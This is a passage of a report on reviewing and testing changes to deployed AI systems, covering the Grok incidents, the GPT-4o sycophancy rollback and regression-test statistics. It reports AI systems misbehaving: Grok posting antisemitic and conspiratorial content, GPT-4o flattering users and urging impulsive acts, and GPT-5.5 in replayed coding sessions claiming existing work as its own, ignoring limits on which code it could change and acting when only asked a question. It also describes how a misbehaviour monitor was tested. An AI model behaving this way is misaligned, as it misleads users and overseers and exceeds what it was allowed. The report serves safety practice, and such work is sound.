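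The choice of model had a far larger effect on *d*′ than the choice of prompt, which is a reason to review a new model more thoroughly than a new sentence in a prompt. However, the models did not all receive the same set of requests. Ten open models received 850 each, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 because of the cost, so a single request was more than 3% of their sample. A small Llama model labelled the answers, and one person who checked 105 of the labels agreed with 69%. The prompts also dealt with safety directly, unlike the 100-word limit.

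Edits to instructions about style may need review, as well as edits to instructions about safety. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, studied 17 open models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. A model processes text in a series of layers. For 100 queries, they compared the activity in each layer with and without each of 20 system prompts. They counted a layer as altered if a standard score of the similarity between the two fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona altered 50% of the layers on average, and prompts that set a format altered 45%. Safety prompts altered only 7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 5% for prompts that said almost nothing.

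Usama and Chang concluded that models register safety prompts without acting on them deeply, which they offered as a reason users can so often talk a model out of its safety instructions. But their measure doesn't capture harm, since the opposite instruction, "you have no restrictions", produced almost the same pattern across layers as instructions to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that a shallow change may be enough to alter refusals. Neither study measured how a word limit affects safety, but the layer results do undermine the idea that an edit is minor because it concerns only style or format.

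Edits to the model itself can look equally harmless. Quantisation stores a model's numbers less precisely, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16, so the model needs less memory. Engineers tend to see it as a way to save money, not as a change in behaviour. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantised two open models of about 7 billion parameters and measured how often each complied with harmful instructions. Before quantisation, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of them and Gemma-7B-Instruct with 9.2%.

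Three of the four methods also trained the model on a few examples during quantisation. With ten harmless examples, the 4-bit versions of Llama complied with 17% to 42% of the harmful instructions, depending on the method, and the 4-bit versions of Gemma with 21% to 39%. Using 8 bits helped only slightly. One 4-bit version of Llama complied with 16.9% of the harmful instructions. It did worse than the original on one test of general usefulness but slightly better on another, MT-Bench (6.71 against 6.65), so a team that checked only MT-Bench would have approved it.

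These figures don't isolate the effect of lower precision, because the extra training could have caused some of the damage. The fourth method, AWQ, involved no such training, but the researchers tested it with an attack that varies the sampling settings. Under that attack, Llama's compliance rose from 29.8% to 42.4% at 4 bits. Both models are now old, and larger ones may be less affected. An operator who wants to treat quantisation as a replacement in kind would need to show that it is one for its own model.

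Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on examples of a particular task) could weaken its safety training, even when the examples were harmless. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found less consistent results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary material such as school mathematics and science questions. After each of five passes through the data, they asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions and used another model, Llama Guard, to judge the answers.

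Harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes and then declined. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started, a 4-billion-parameter model was safer, and only the smallest model was more harmful on average. So testing the version saved after the second pass gives little information about the safety of the version saved after the fifth, even though both were trained on the same data.

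The tests could also mislead. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions had learned to reply with a single letter, even to a request for dangerous information, and Llama Guard marked many of these useless replies as unsafe. Changing the judge or the set of questions could also change the conclusion. The evidence is clearer for image generators. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning them on harmless pictures often brought back unsafe images that safety training had suppressed, though language models may not behave the same way.

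This evidence shows that nobody can safely assume an edit is harmless because it looks small or has a harmless purpose. It does not measure how often small edits cause harm in today's commercial products.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can tag it in a post and get a public reply. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI and the press attributed the posts to different parts of the system.

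xAI published its explanation late that Friday, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated an "upstream code path", which brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones it had meant to retire. They stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot. Its staff then ran experiments to find out which lines were responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. The company blamed the instructions and not the underlying model.

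Reporters had already noticed a different edit in Grok's system prompt, which xAI published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The new version instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) cited The Verge in dating this edit to the 4 July weekend. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also linked the posts to a weekend update. An expert interviewed for *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) put the edit on Monday 7 July.

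Both edits came before the posts, so the order of events does not show which one caused them. The timing fits xAI's account somewhat better, because the worst posts appeared within a day of the code change. The public edit seems to have had a milder effect of its own. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, published on the morning of 8 July, described users complaining that Grok had moved to the right and did not mention Hitler. The New York Times tested Grok and found that its answers had moved right on more than half the questions by 11 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

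xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on the Tuesday night, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*, so somebody there may have suspected it. But The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* pointed out that the prompt xAI published after the incident still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok had empirical evidence for them. This suggests xAI did not think the line was enough to cause the posts by itself, though the company had also rebuilt the surrounding system.

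xAI's account warrants caution because obsolete code is a more comfortable explanation for the company than a deliberate instruction, and outsiders had no documentation of the whole system to check it against. Musk had also said that Grok was too compliant with users, but Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified" in a press report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Both edits may also have contributed, one by making Grok more willing to offend and the other by making it copy the tone of extremist threads.

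Either account can help an operator decide which edits need a review. If the reporters were right, a sentence or two about tone needed a serious review. If xAI was right, other code added the old instructions to what the model received, so a review that only compared versions of the prompt file could have missed the change. xAI had promised after an incident in May that employees could not modify the prompt without review, but an engineer working on upstream code may not think of a change there as modifying the prompt.

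A practical safeguard, again an inference, is to save the full text the model receives in a fixed set of sample conversations and compare it before and after every code edit. If an edit restored retired instructions, they would show up as added lines, whichever file they came from.

The published prompt may be only a small part of that text. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared the prompts that Anthropic published for five Claude models with longer versions that other people said they had extracted. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the extracted ones 20,215. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the extracted versions are complete or accurate, but four of the five contained most of the published wording. If the extracted versions are roughly right, a reviewer who read only the published prompt would see about 15% of the text.

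### The cost of reviewing everything

Developers can reasonably object that reviewing every edit would prevent them from ever releasing anything. Patsakis and colleagues studied 407 prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 companies and found that successive versions of a prompt could differ by thousands of words. Delay is also a safety problem, because some of the waiting edits fix hazards.

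Suppose a team makes 40 edits a week and a full review takes two working days. Reviewing every edit in full would take 80 working days each week, or 16 people working full-time. Suppose instead that 24 of the edits are exempt and take five minutes each to record, 13 need a one-hour review, and only three need a full one. The total falls to about eight working days. These numbers are invented, but the saving will be large whenever most edits are routine.

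OSHA's non-binding guidance matches the depth of a review to the complexity of the change. For AI, an edit can be exempt if the models receive the same text and process it in the same way. If something differs but the existing tests can measure the likely effects, the edit needs a short review, in which a second person checks the reasoning and the team reruns those tests on the whole deployed configuration. An edit needs a full review if it weakens a safeguard, alters the model itself or could cause harm that the existing tests would not detect. The reviewers must work out what could go wrong and write new tests for it. Anyone in doubt should choose the more thorough review.

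The table applies these rules to the medication assistant. The boundaries are inference, and another operator might reasonably draw some of them elsewhere.

| Edit | Review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on the website's help page | Exempt | The text never reaches the model. |
| Move the identical configuration to another server of the same type | Exempt | The models receive the same text and run in the same way. |
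| Correct a spelling mistake in the system prompt | Short | The model receives different text, and a missing "not" is also a typing mistake. |
| Tell the assistant to sound warmer | Short if the tests include users who insist on a wrong dose, otherwise full | A friendlier assistant may also agree too easily. |
| Lower the default reasoning effort (how much working the model produces before it answers) | Short | The existing tests can show whether doses and referrals get worse. Any decline leads to a full review. |
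| Lower the classifier's blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 | Short | The classifier will block more, so the main risk is that it stops harmless questions. |
| Raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 | Full | Some messages that the classifier used to block will get through. |
| Rewrite the code that retrieves leaflets | Short if sample questions bring up identical text, otherwise full | The Grok incident may have begun with a code change of this general kind. |
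| Keep answers under 100 words | Full | The model has to leave something out, and no existing test looks for missing warnings. |
| Quantise the model from 16 bits to 4 | Full | Chen and colleagues found large safety losses in small models that still scored well on usefulness. |
| Fine-tune the model on past customer questions | Full | Harmless training data can alter refusals, and the effect can vary from one saved version to the next. |

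Choosing which edits to review by subject would be simpler but would miss too much. In the prompts Patsakis and colleagues collected, about 5% of the words dealt mainly with safety policy and 58% with tools and procedures, by their rough count. A rule that required review only for edits to safety paragraphs would have let the 100-word limit through without review.

### What tiers can miss

The person who wrote an edit will often be the one who assigns its tier, and they may have the same blind spot as the managers at Flixborough. A colleague can regularly reclassify a few exempt edits without seeing the original decision. Frequent disagreement would mean that the rules are unclear or that people are applying them too loosely.

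Small losses can also add up. If a short review accepts any edit that lowers the referral rate by no more than half a percentage point, 20 such edits could lower it from 99% to 89%. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing each new version with both the previous version and the last one that passed a full review, and by treating the specification's 99% as a fixed minimum.

Two edits that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined. The owner's 100-word limit might pass a full review because the essential warnings just fit. A month later, the legal department asks for a 40-word disclaimer at the start of every answer. The disclaimer contains only accurate legal information, so it looks as if it needs only a short, easy review, but it leaves just 60 words for the medicine. A reviewer who looked only at the disclaimer would have no reason to think about ibuprofen and stomach ulcers.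 The earlier reviewer therefore has to record what the approval depended on, in this case that the model has all 100 words available for its answer.

Behaviour can also change when nobody at the company has edited anything. Soon after xAI released Grok 4, users who asked for its surname got undesirable answers. The model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). The meme came from the previous model's posts of 8 July. Review tiers do not cover this kind of change because there is no edit to classify, so an assistant that reads live web pages needs to be retested on a schedule.

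## Testing what a change does to safety before release

When a change needs a full review, someone has to predict its possible effects before anyone measures them. OSHA's rule requires a technical basis and an assessment of the safety impact, but leaves the form to the employer. For an AI system, one page is usually enough. It should cover the intended effect, the behaviours that could get worse, the safeguards that depend on the changed part, and a test for each hazard. The first two items come from the rule, and the other two are inferred.

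### Stating the purpose and the hazards

The owner of the medication assistant wants to keep answers under 100 words. Her technical basis should give the reason, that customers struggle to read 250 words on a phone. It should also include a prediction that a test could contradict, such as that at least 95% of answers will stay within the limit. "Improve the user experience" would be useless as a technical basis because no test result could contradict it.

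She then lists what could get worse. A model can shorten an answer in several ways, and some of them are dangerous.

| What could get worse | How the word limit could cause it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing warnings | The model keeps the dose and drops the warning. | New questions from people to whom a particular warning applies, with a pharmacist's list of what each answer must include |
| Lost referrals | The model cuts the advice to see a pharmacist from an answer about a small child. | The existing referral questions |
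| Half-answered questions | Someone asks about two medicines and the model covers only one. | New questions that name two medicines |
| Needless refusals | "Ask your doctor" is a very short answer. | Ordinary questions about adult doses |

Changing the length of a model's answers may also affect safety. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The company had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI did not give a cause, so the link between length and flags remains a guess.

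The safeguards that depend on the altered part are easier to overlook. Suppose a safety classifier screens the assistant's answers, and engineers chose its threshold using 250-word answers. If a change makes the answers shorter, the classifier has less text to judge and may make more mistakes, even though nobody has changed it. Similarly, the new pipe at Flixborough made the unaltered safety valves useless. Pharmacists might also check a weekly sample of answers containing the words "do not take". If the assistant drops its warnings, it will produce fewer of those answers, so the pharmacists will see less of the problem as it gets worse.

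Writing all this down can improve the edit before anybody runs a test. The owner might realise that she could exclude warnings from the word count, which would remove much of the first hazard.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers are unlikely to test for a hazard that nobody has written down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the company missed one in a failed update to GPT-4o. GPT-4o was then a main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to the company's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

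OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning that combines several scores for each answer, called reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model. This update combined candidate improvements involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, each of which had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

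A calculation with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Someone tells a chatbot that they plan to quit their job tonight. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Engineers are considering two new signals that each score the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If they add one with a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66, so a team that tested each signal alone would approve both. If they add both, each with a fifth of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

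OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the combined model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mainly with malicious users, whereas a flattering model can harm people who trust it. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test against the old one, and they seemed to like it.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn good ratings. A test that mostly measures those ratings can't reveal the side effects of training for them.

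Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could check their impressions, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to choose between favourable metrics and the concerns of a few testers, and it released the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In the release notes for 25 April, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds" but did not suggest any risk. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

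Accounts differ on what the testers reported. OpenAI wrote that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers approved it anyway because users returned more often. OpenAI's version reflects better on its managers, because overruling a vague doubt is easier to excuse than overruling a specific warning. In both versions, OpenAI gave more weight to a favourable measure of popularity than to the testers' judgement. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, called this the company's biggest mistake.

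OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, should also have prompted a test for sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the document had a whole section against sycophancy. OpenAI released a model that broke this requirement, and none of its launch tests covered it.

OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways, although the case is sometimes described as one of moving too fast without checks. The review was inadequate, so a rule that every model update must be reviewed would have changed nothing. A hazard statement might have helped, because it is fairly obvious that people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them when a new reward is based on ratings, though this is more obvious now than it was in April 2025.

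### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to try an opt-in "alpha" phase with some users, and to publish the known limitations of even small updates.

OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety document for its next main model, gave sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the model that replaced it, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward during training. The improvement may well be real, but the earlier problem with thumbs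 ratings is a good reason to want a measure that played no part in training.

OpenAI also published a before-and-after comparison for an update between major releases. In October 2025 it changed how its default model responded to people in distress. It tested the new version against the 15 August version and created new evaluation sets to do so.

It is harder to tell whether bad results now stop a launch. The GPT-5 card reported that the new model did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, by statistically significant margins, and OpenAI released it anyway. Its researchers had read the exploitative answers and judged them low in severity, which is a reasonable ground for approval. For threatening hate speech, the card noted that o4-mini scored about the same. That is a poor ground for approval, because a weakness isn't safe just because another model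 shares it. A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra described an alignment evaluation that could block the model even from internal use. But OpenAI writes system cards for models it releases, so they are unlikely to record launches it stopped.

OpenAI's record on communicating changes is uneven. When it updated its voice feature in June 2025, it listed known limitations, including rare sounds resembling adverts or background music. Its notes for updates to the tone of its chat models in February, March and May 2026 described improvements but listed no known limitations in the models' behaviour. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that one model spent thinking at two settings and unintentionally reduced it at a third. It corrected the mistake on 4 February, more than three weeks later.

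Published test results can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI said its evaluations of GPT-5.3 Instant applied to the version shipped on 26 February 2026. By 16 March, it had announced another update.

### Running a regression test

The medication assistant's owner can avoid some of these problems by deciding on the test before she sees any results. She saves the old and new deployed configurations in full and checks that the word limit is the only difference between them. She should also check the test setup. OpenAI had to correct its results on a set of health questions after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had configured the evaluation wrongly.

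She then needs a set of test questions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, fixed set that combines ordinary tasks with failures the team has seen before, and reruns it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the main documents change. OpenAI similarly tests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) from earlier rounds of testing. A fixed set makes versions comparable, but over time developers learn to pass it. *RADE* (2026) therefore pairs a permanent set with a new one for each update.

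Both versions answer the same questions, and graders see the answers in random order without knowing which version wrote them. Asking the same questions matters because an average can hide individual losses. *RADE* proposes a simple measure of how much has changed,

*D* = Pr[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)],

where *g* is the type of outcome for question *x*, such as answering, refusing or referring the user to a person. If the new version starts refusing 30 questions out of 1,000 and stops refusing 30 others, the refusal rate stays the same but *D* is 6%, and somebody should read those 60 answers.

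As *RADE* acknowledges, this measure misses changes in the content of an answer if the type of outcome stays the same. An ibuprofen answer without the ulcer warning still counts as an answer, so *D* would not detect the hazard that worries the owner most. She has to score missing warnings separately.

She can't count on an easy way to predict which answers will get worse, either. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates on six benchmarks and found that signals such as the new model's confidence worked for some tasks but not others.

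A single changed answer may be due to chance, and an overall average may hide a serious problem in one area. *CASPER* (2026) recommends judging groups of related prompts instead, such as all the questions from people with stomach ulcers. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) reached a similar view after an exploratory study of several model versions, in which tests organised by type of risk showed declines that did not appear in overall scores. They also proposed "compatibility gates", which block an update until it meets set standards in each category.

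Harmful compliance (helping with something the model should refuse) and over-refusal (refusing something it should help with) need separate scores. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that some prompts make a model refuse more of everything. If the owner added the two error rates, a version that needlessly refused 5% more ordinary questions and wrongly answered 5% fewer dangerous ones would look unchanged. OpenAI reported both rates in its GPT-6 Astra card and claimed an improvement on each.

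If a release contains several edits, the team must test the exact combination that users will get. Three edits have eight possible combinations and ten have 1,024, so nobody can test them all thoroughly. A practical approach is to test the final combination first and, if it fails, remove one edit at a time. In the reward example above, removing either new signal fixes the problem. An engineer who stopped after the first removal would blame one signal and might later add the other to a system that already has a similar pair.

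### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the old version omits a necessary warning in 1% of answers and the new one in 2%. The owner wants an 80% chance of detecting this rise (80% power). She also wants only a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, if there is none (a two-sided 5% level). If each version answers its own separate sample of questions, the number needed per version is approximately

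*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ is 0.01 and *p*₂ is 0.02, and *z*₁ = 1.96 and *z*₂ = 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% level and 80% power. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 questions per version. With the 600 questions she used last time, her chance of detecting the rise would be only about 30%. Detecting a jump from 1% to 5% would need only about 280 questions per version.

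Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number. Let *b* be the share of questions on which only the new version omits the warning, and *c* the share on which only the old one does. Questions on which both succeed or both fail reveal nothing about the difference, so

*n* ≈ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)².

If 1.5% of answers get worse (*b*) and 0.5% get better (*c*), she needs about 1,570 questions. She should expect roughly 24 answers to get worse and 8 to get better. If the edit had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

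These numbers assume perfect grading. If a grader wrongly reports a missing warning in 2% of complete answers, the separate-sample test needs about 5,500 questions per version instead of 2,300, because false alarms obscure the real rise. Somebody also has to read the failures to find out why a score fell. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the score for avoiding hateful content fell from 0.943 to 0.868, but OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

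A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. In the same card, the score on extremism fell from 1.000 to 0.925, and OpenAI wrote that the declines in most categories were not significant. If a category had only 40 prompts, that fall would mean three new failures, which could easily be chance or the first sign of a serious problem. For a safety test, it is better to require evidence that the new version is not meaningfully worse. The owner could release it only if the 95% confidence interval for the increase in missing warnings lies entirely below one percentage point. If the true rate of missing warnings is still 1%, she needs about 1,550 questions per version for an 80% chance of passing.

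The number of questions, the pass mark and the response to a failure must all be set before testing starts. Suppose a version that is twice as bad has a 20% chance of passing each test. If the team can make up to three attempts, with new questions each time, that version's chance of passing rises to 49%. After a failure, the team should therefore revise the edit before testing again. The team can stop early if it finds a severe failure, such as a dangerous dose, because stopping can at worst delay the release.

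If a test finds no failures in 300 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be close to 1%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of producing no failures in 300 trials. For zero failures in *n* trials, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*. A few days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

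The trials also have to be independent. If the owner writes 30 questions and paraphrases each one ten times, the results for paraphrases of the same question will be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 prompts provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones, and a test with no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of more than 5%.

### What a formal guarantee can cover

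Regression tests examine a new version once it exists. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed a way to limit an update in advance. They treated the model's internal numbers, its parameters, as a single point θ in a space with one dimension per parameter. Retraining moves the point. The researchers looked for a region *T* around the current point in which every possible model θ′ satisfies

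E[φ(θ′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ δ.

In this formula, φ is a failure score for an input *x* with correct answer *y*, E is the average over the inputs the model will receive, and δ is the highest acceptable average score. If later training moves the model out of the region, the method returns it to the nearest point inside. The guarantee then holds whatever data or training method the engineers use.

In practice the region is a box that gives each parameter a permitted range. The method carries these ranges through the network layer by layer to find a limit on how bad the output could get. The method is conservative, so it may forbid safe updates but will not certify a box that breaks the limit on the test examples.

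Those examples are only a sample, so the researchers add a margin. For a score between 0 and 1 and *N* examples, the worst failure rate that the method calculates for the sample must be no more than

δ − √[ln(1/β) / (2*N*)],

where β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 2% with 95% confidence, when the calculated worst case is 1%, an operator would need about 15,000 examples.

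The guarantee holds only if the original model already meets the limit, the score has an upper and a lower bound, and the examples are independent and come from the same population of inputs as real use. A set of specially chosen hard cases does not meet this last condition. Even when all the conditions are met, the guarantee covers only the average of the chosen score, so it cannot rule out a single lethal answer or a hazard that the score does not measure.

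Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers and on classifiers for hate speech and for sentiment in reviews. They reported that the bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider, and that the early layers may end up almost frozen. Nobody could currently use these results to certify the medication assistant's main model. A safety classifier is a more plausible candidate, because an operator might retrain only its last layer and want proof that it still catches most of the messages it caught before. The method would not help with the 100-word limit, because a prompt edit changes the model's inputs, not its parameters.

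### Behaviour that nobody thought to test

Testers only find what they look for, and OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o update that its evaluations would not catch everything. Using test material that the testers did not invent partly addresses this problem.

OpenAI tried this before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, and again for GPT-5.5 the following month. In the second test, it took recent conversations with the older model, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. Software then labelled the new answers. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of them might break its policy on harassment, before any other safeguards acted. At that rate, a test of 300 typical prompts would have an 85% chance of finding no such answer.

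Replaying conversations has weaknesses. OpenAI warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases, partly because conversations change over time and partly because it cannot fully reconstruct the original setting. The new model also writes only the last answer, so the method can't show how a long conversation with it would have gone. If the labels cover only known problems, the method may miss unfamiliar ones.

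OpenAI measured this last weakness when it replayed its own staff's coding sessions with GPT-5.5. It used another model as a monitor to rate misbehaviour from 0 to 4. To imitate an unknown problem, the researchers removed a known category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half of them at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so most of the serious cases would have been detected but left unread. OpenAI was working on ways to bring unusual lower-level cases to people's attention.

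Reading the flagged sessions showed that GPT-5.5 sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question.

The medication assistant's owner can do the same on a small scale. She could replay a few thousand past questions, with names removed, and ask a pharmacist who hasn't seen her hazard table to read the pairs of answers that differ most. The pharmacist might notice that the short answers no longer say how long to wait between doses, an omission that isn't in the table.

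## Authorising changes and preventing unauthorised ones

Someone has to read the test results and decide whether the change goes ahead, and the operator has to stop people from making changes without that decision. xAI said that on two occasions in the first half of 2025, people changed Grok's instructions without the company's approval.

### The Grok edits of February and May 2025

In February 2025, users of X found a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI let them see: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the edit and said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Babuschkin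 added that Musk had not been involved and that "the system is working as it should".

Users could read Grok's system prompt, which helped them catch the edit. But one employee had been able to change the answers Grok gave the public without a second person agreeing. Either xAI had no approval rule for prompts, or it had one that staff could ignore.

On 14 May, Grok began telling X users about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, regardless of what they had asked. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that users had asked about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC reproduced the behaviour.

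xAI explained itself the next day, in a post that VentureBeat quoted in full. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, it wrote, "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had a review process for prompt changes, and it said that this process "was circumvented".

Outsiders saw the replies, but the explanation for them comes only from xAI. A prompt edit is plausible, because a standing instruction could easily make a chatbot return to one subject in unrelated conversations. No independent party has established the exact wording of the edit, how it got past the review, who made it or why. The phrase "rogue employee" came from one of Grok's replies. xAI did not identify anyone, though its promise to stop employees from editing without review implies it blamed an insider.

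Grok's statements about itself are not evidence either. Some of its replies to users stated that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, while its reply to CNBC stated that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reproduced what Grok had presented as its temporary prompt, but a language model can invent such a text. The Decoder also reported that on 15 May Grok had cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible.

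### What xAI's remedies could fix

xAI promised to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and to publish its prompts on GitHub.

The extra checks address the bypass most directly. xAI did not describe them, so outsiders can't tell whether they were new instructions to staff or software that blocks an edit. If they apply only to the prompt file, they might also miss problems like the July incident, which xAI traced to upstream code.

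The monitoring team addresses slow detection. Somebody made the May edit in the middle of the night in California, when few staff were likely to be watching. Monitoring can shorten an incident but not prevent one, and xAI described the team as a precaution in case its other measures failed. The July instructions stayed live for 16 hours, and xAI hasn't said whether the team was working by then.

Publishing the prompts lets outsiders catch bad edits, as they had in February. But someone who bypasses the review can also bypass publication, unless software automatically publishes whatever prompt the live system is using. Publishing the prompt also doesn't reveal retraining. The Decoder reported that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer called Musk and Trump major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as fine-tuning.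 Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody called for openness about those controls too.

### Whether the published prompts have matched the live ones

xAI did use the repository as promised at least once. When it adjusted Grok 4's prompt in July 2025, it published the edit, and Willison linked to it. The same month he found a serious gap, described in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI had blamed the antisemitic posts partly on a line about not being afraid to offend people, but that line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Willison called the manual process for updating the repository "clearly not adequate" and recommended automatic updates.

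Later evidence is mixed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, described xAI as regularly releasing its prompts. The institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and two other uses. But earlier that autumn, xAI's GitHub page showed that the repository was last updated on 2 September. By the end of May 2026, the repository had gone about six months without a change, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*. This is a weak source because SourcePulse is an automated tracker and the same page calls the repository "actively updated".

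In April 2026 Willison wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts for its chat products. He evidently no longer counted xAI but didn't explain why. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* praised Anthropic for publishing its prompts.

The repository probably fell behind the live prompts, since it would be surprising for xAI to leave them unchanged for six months in a product under constant development. Nobody outside the company can see the live text to check. The published files are also templates that xAI's code fills in for each conversation, so even an up-to-date file is only part of what the model receives.

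### Approval rules and technical barriers

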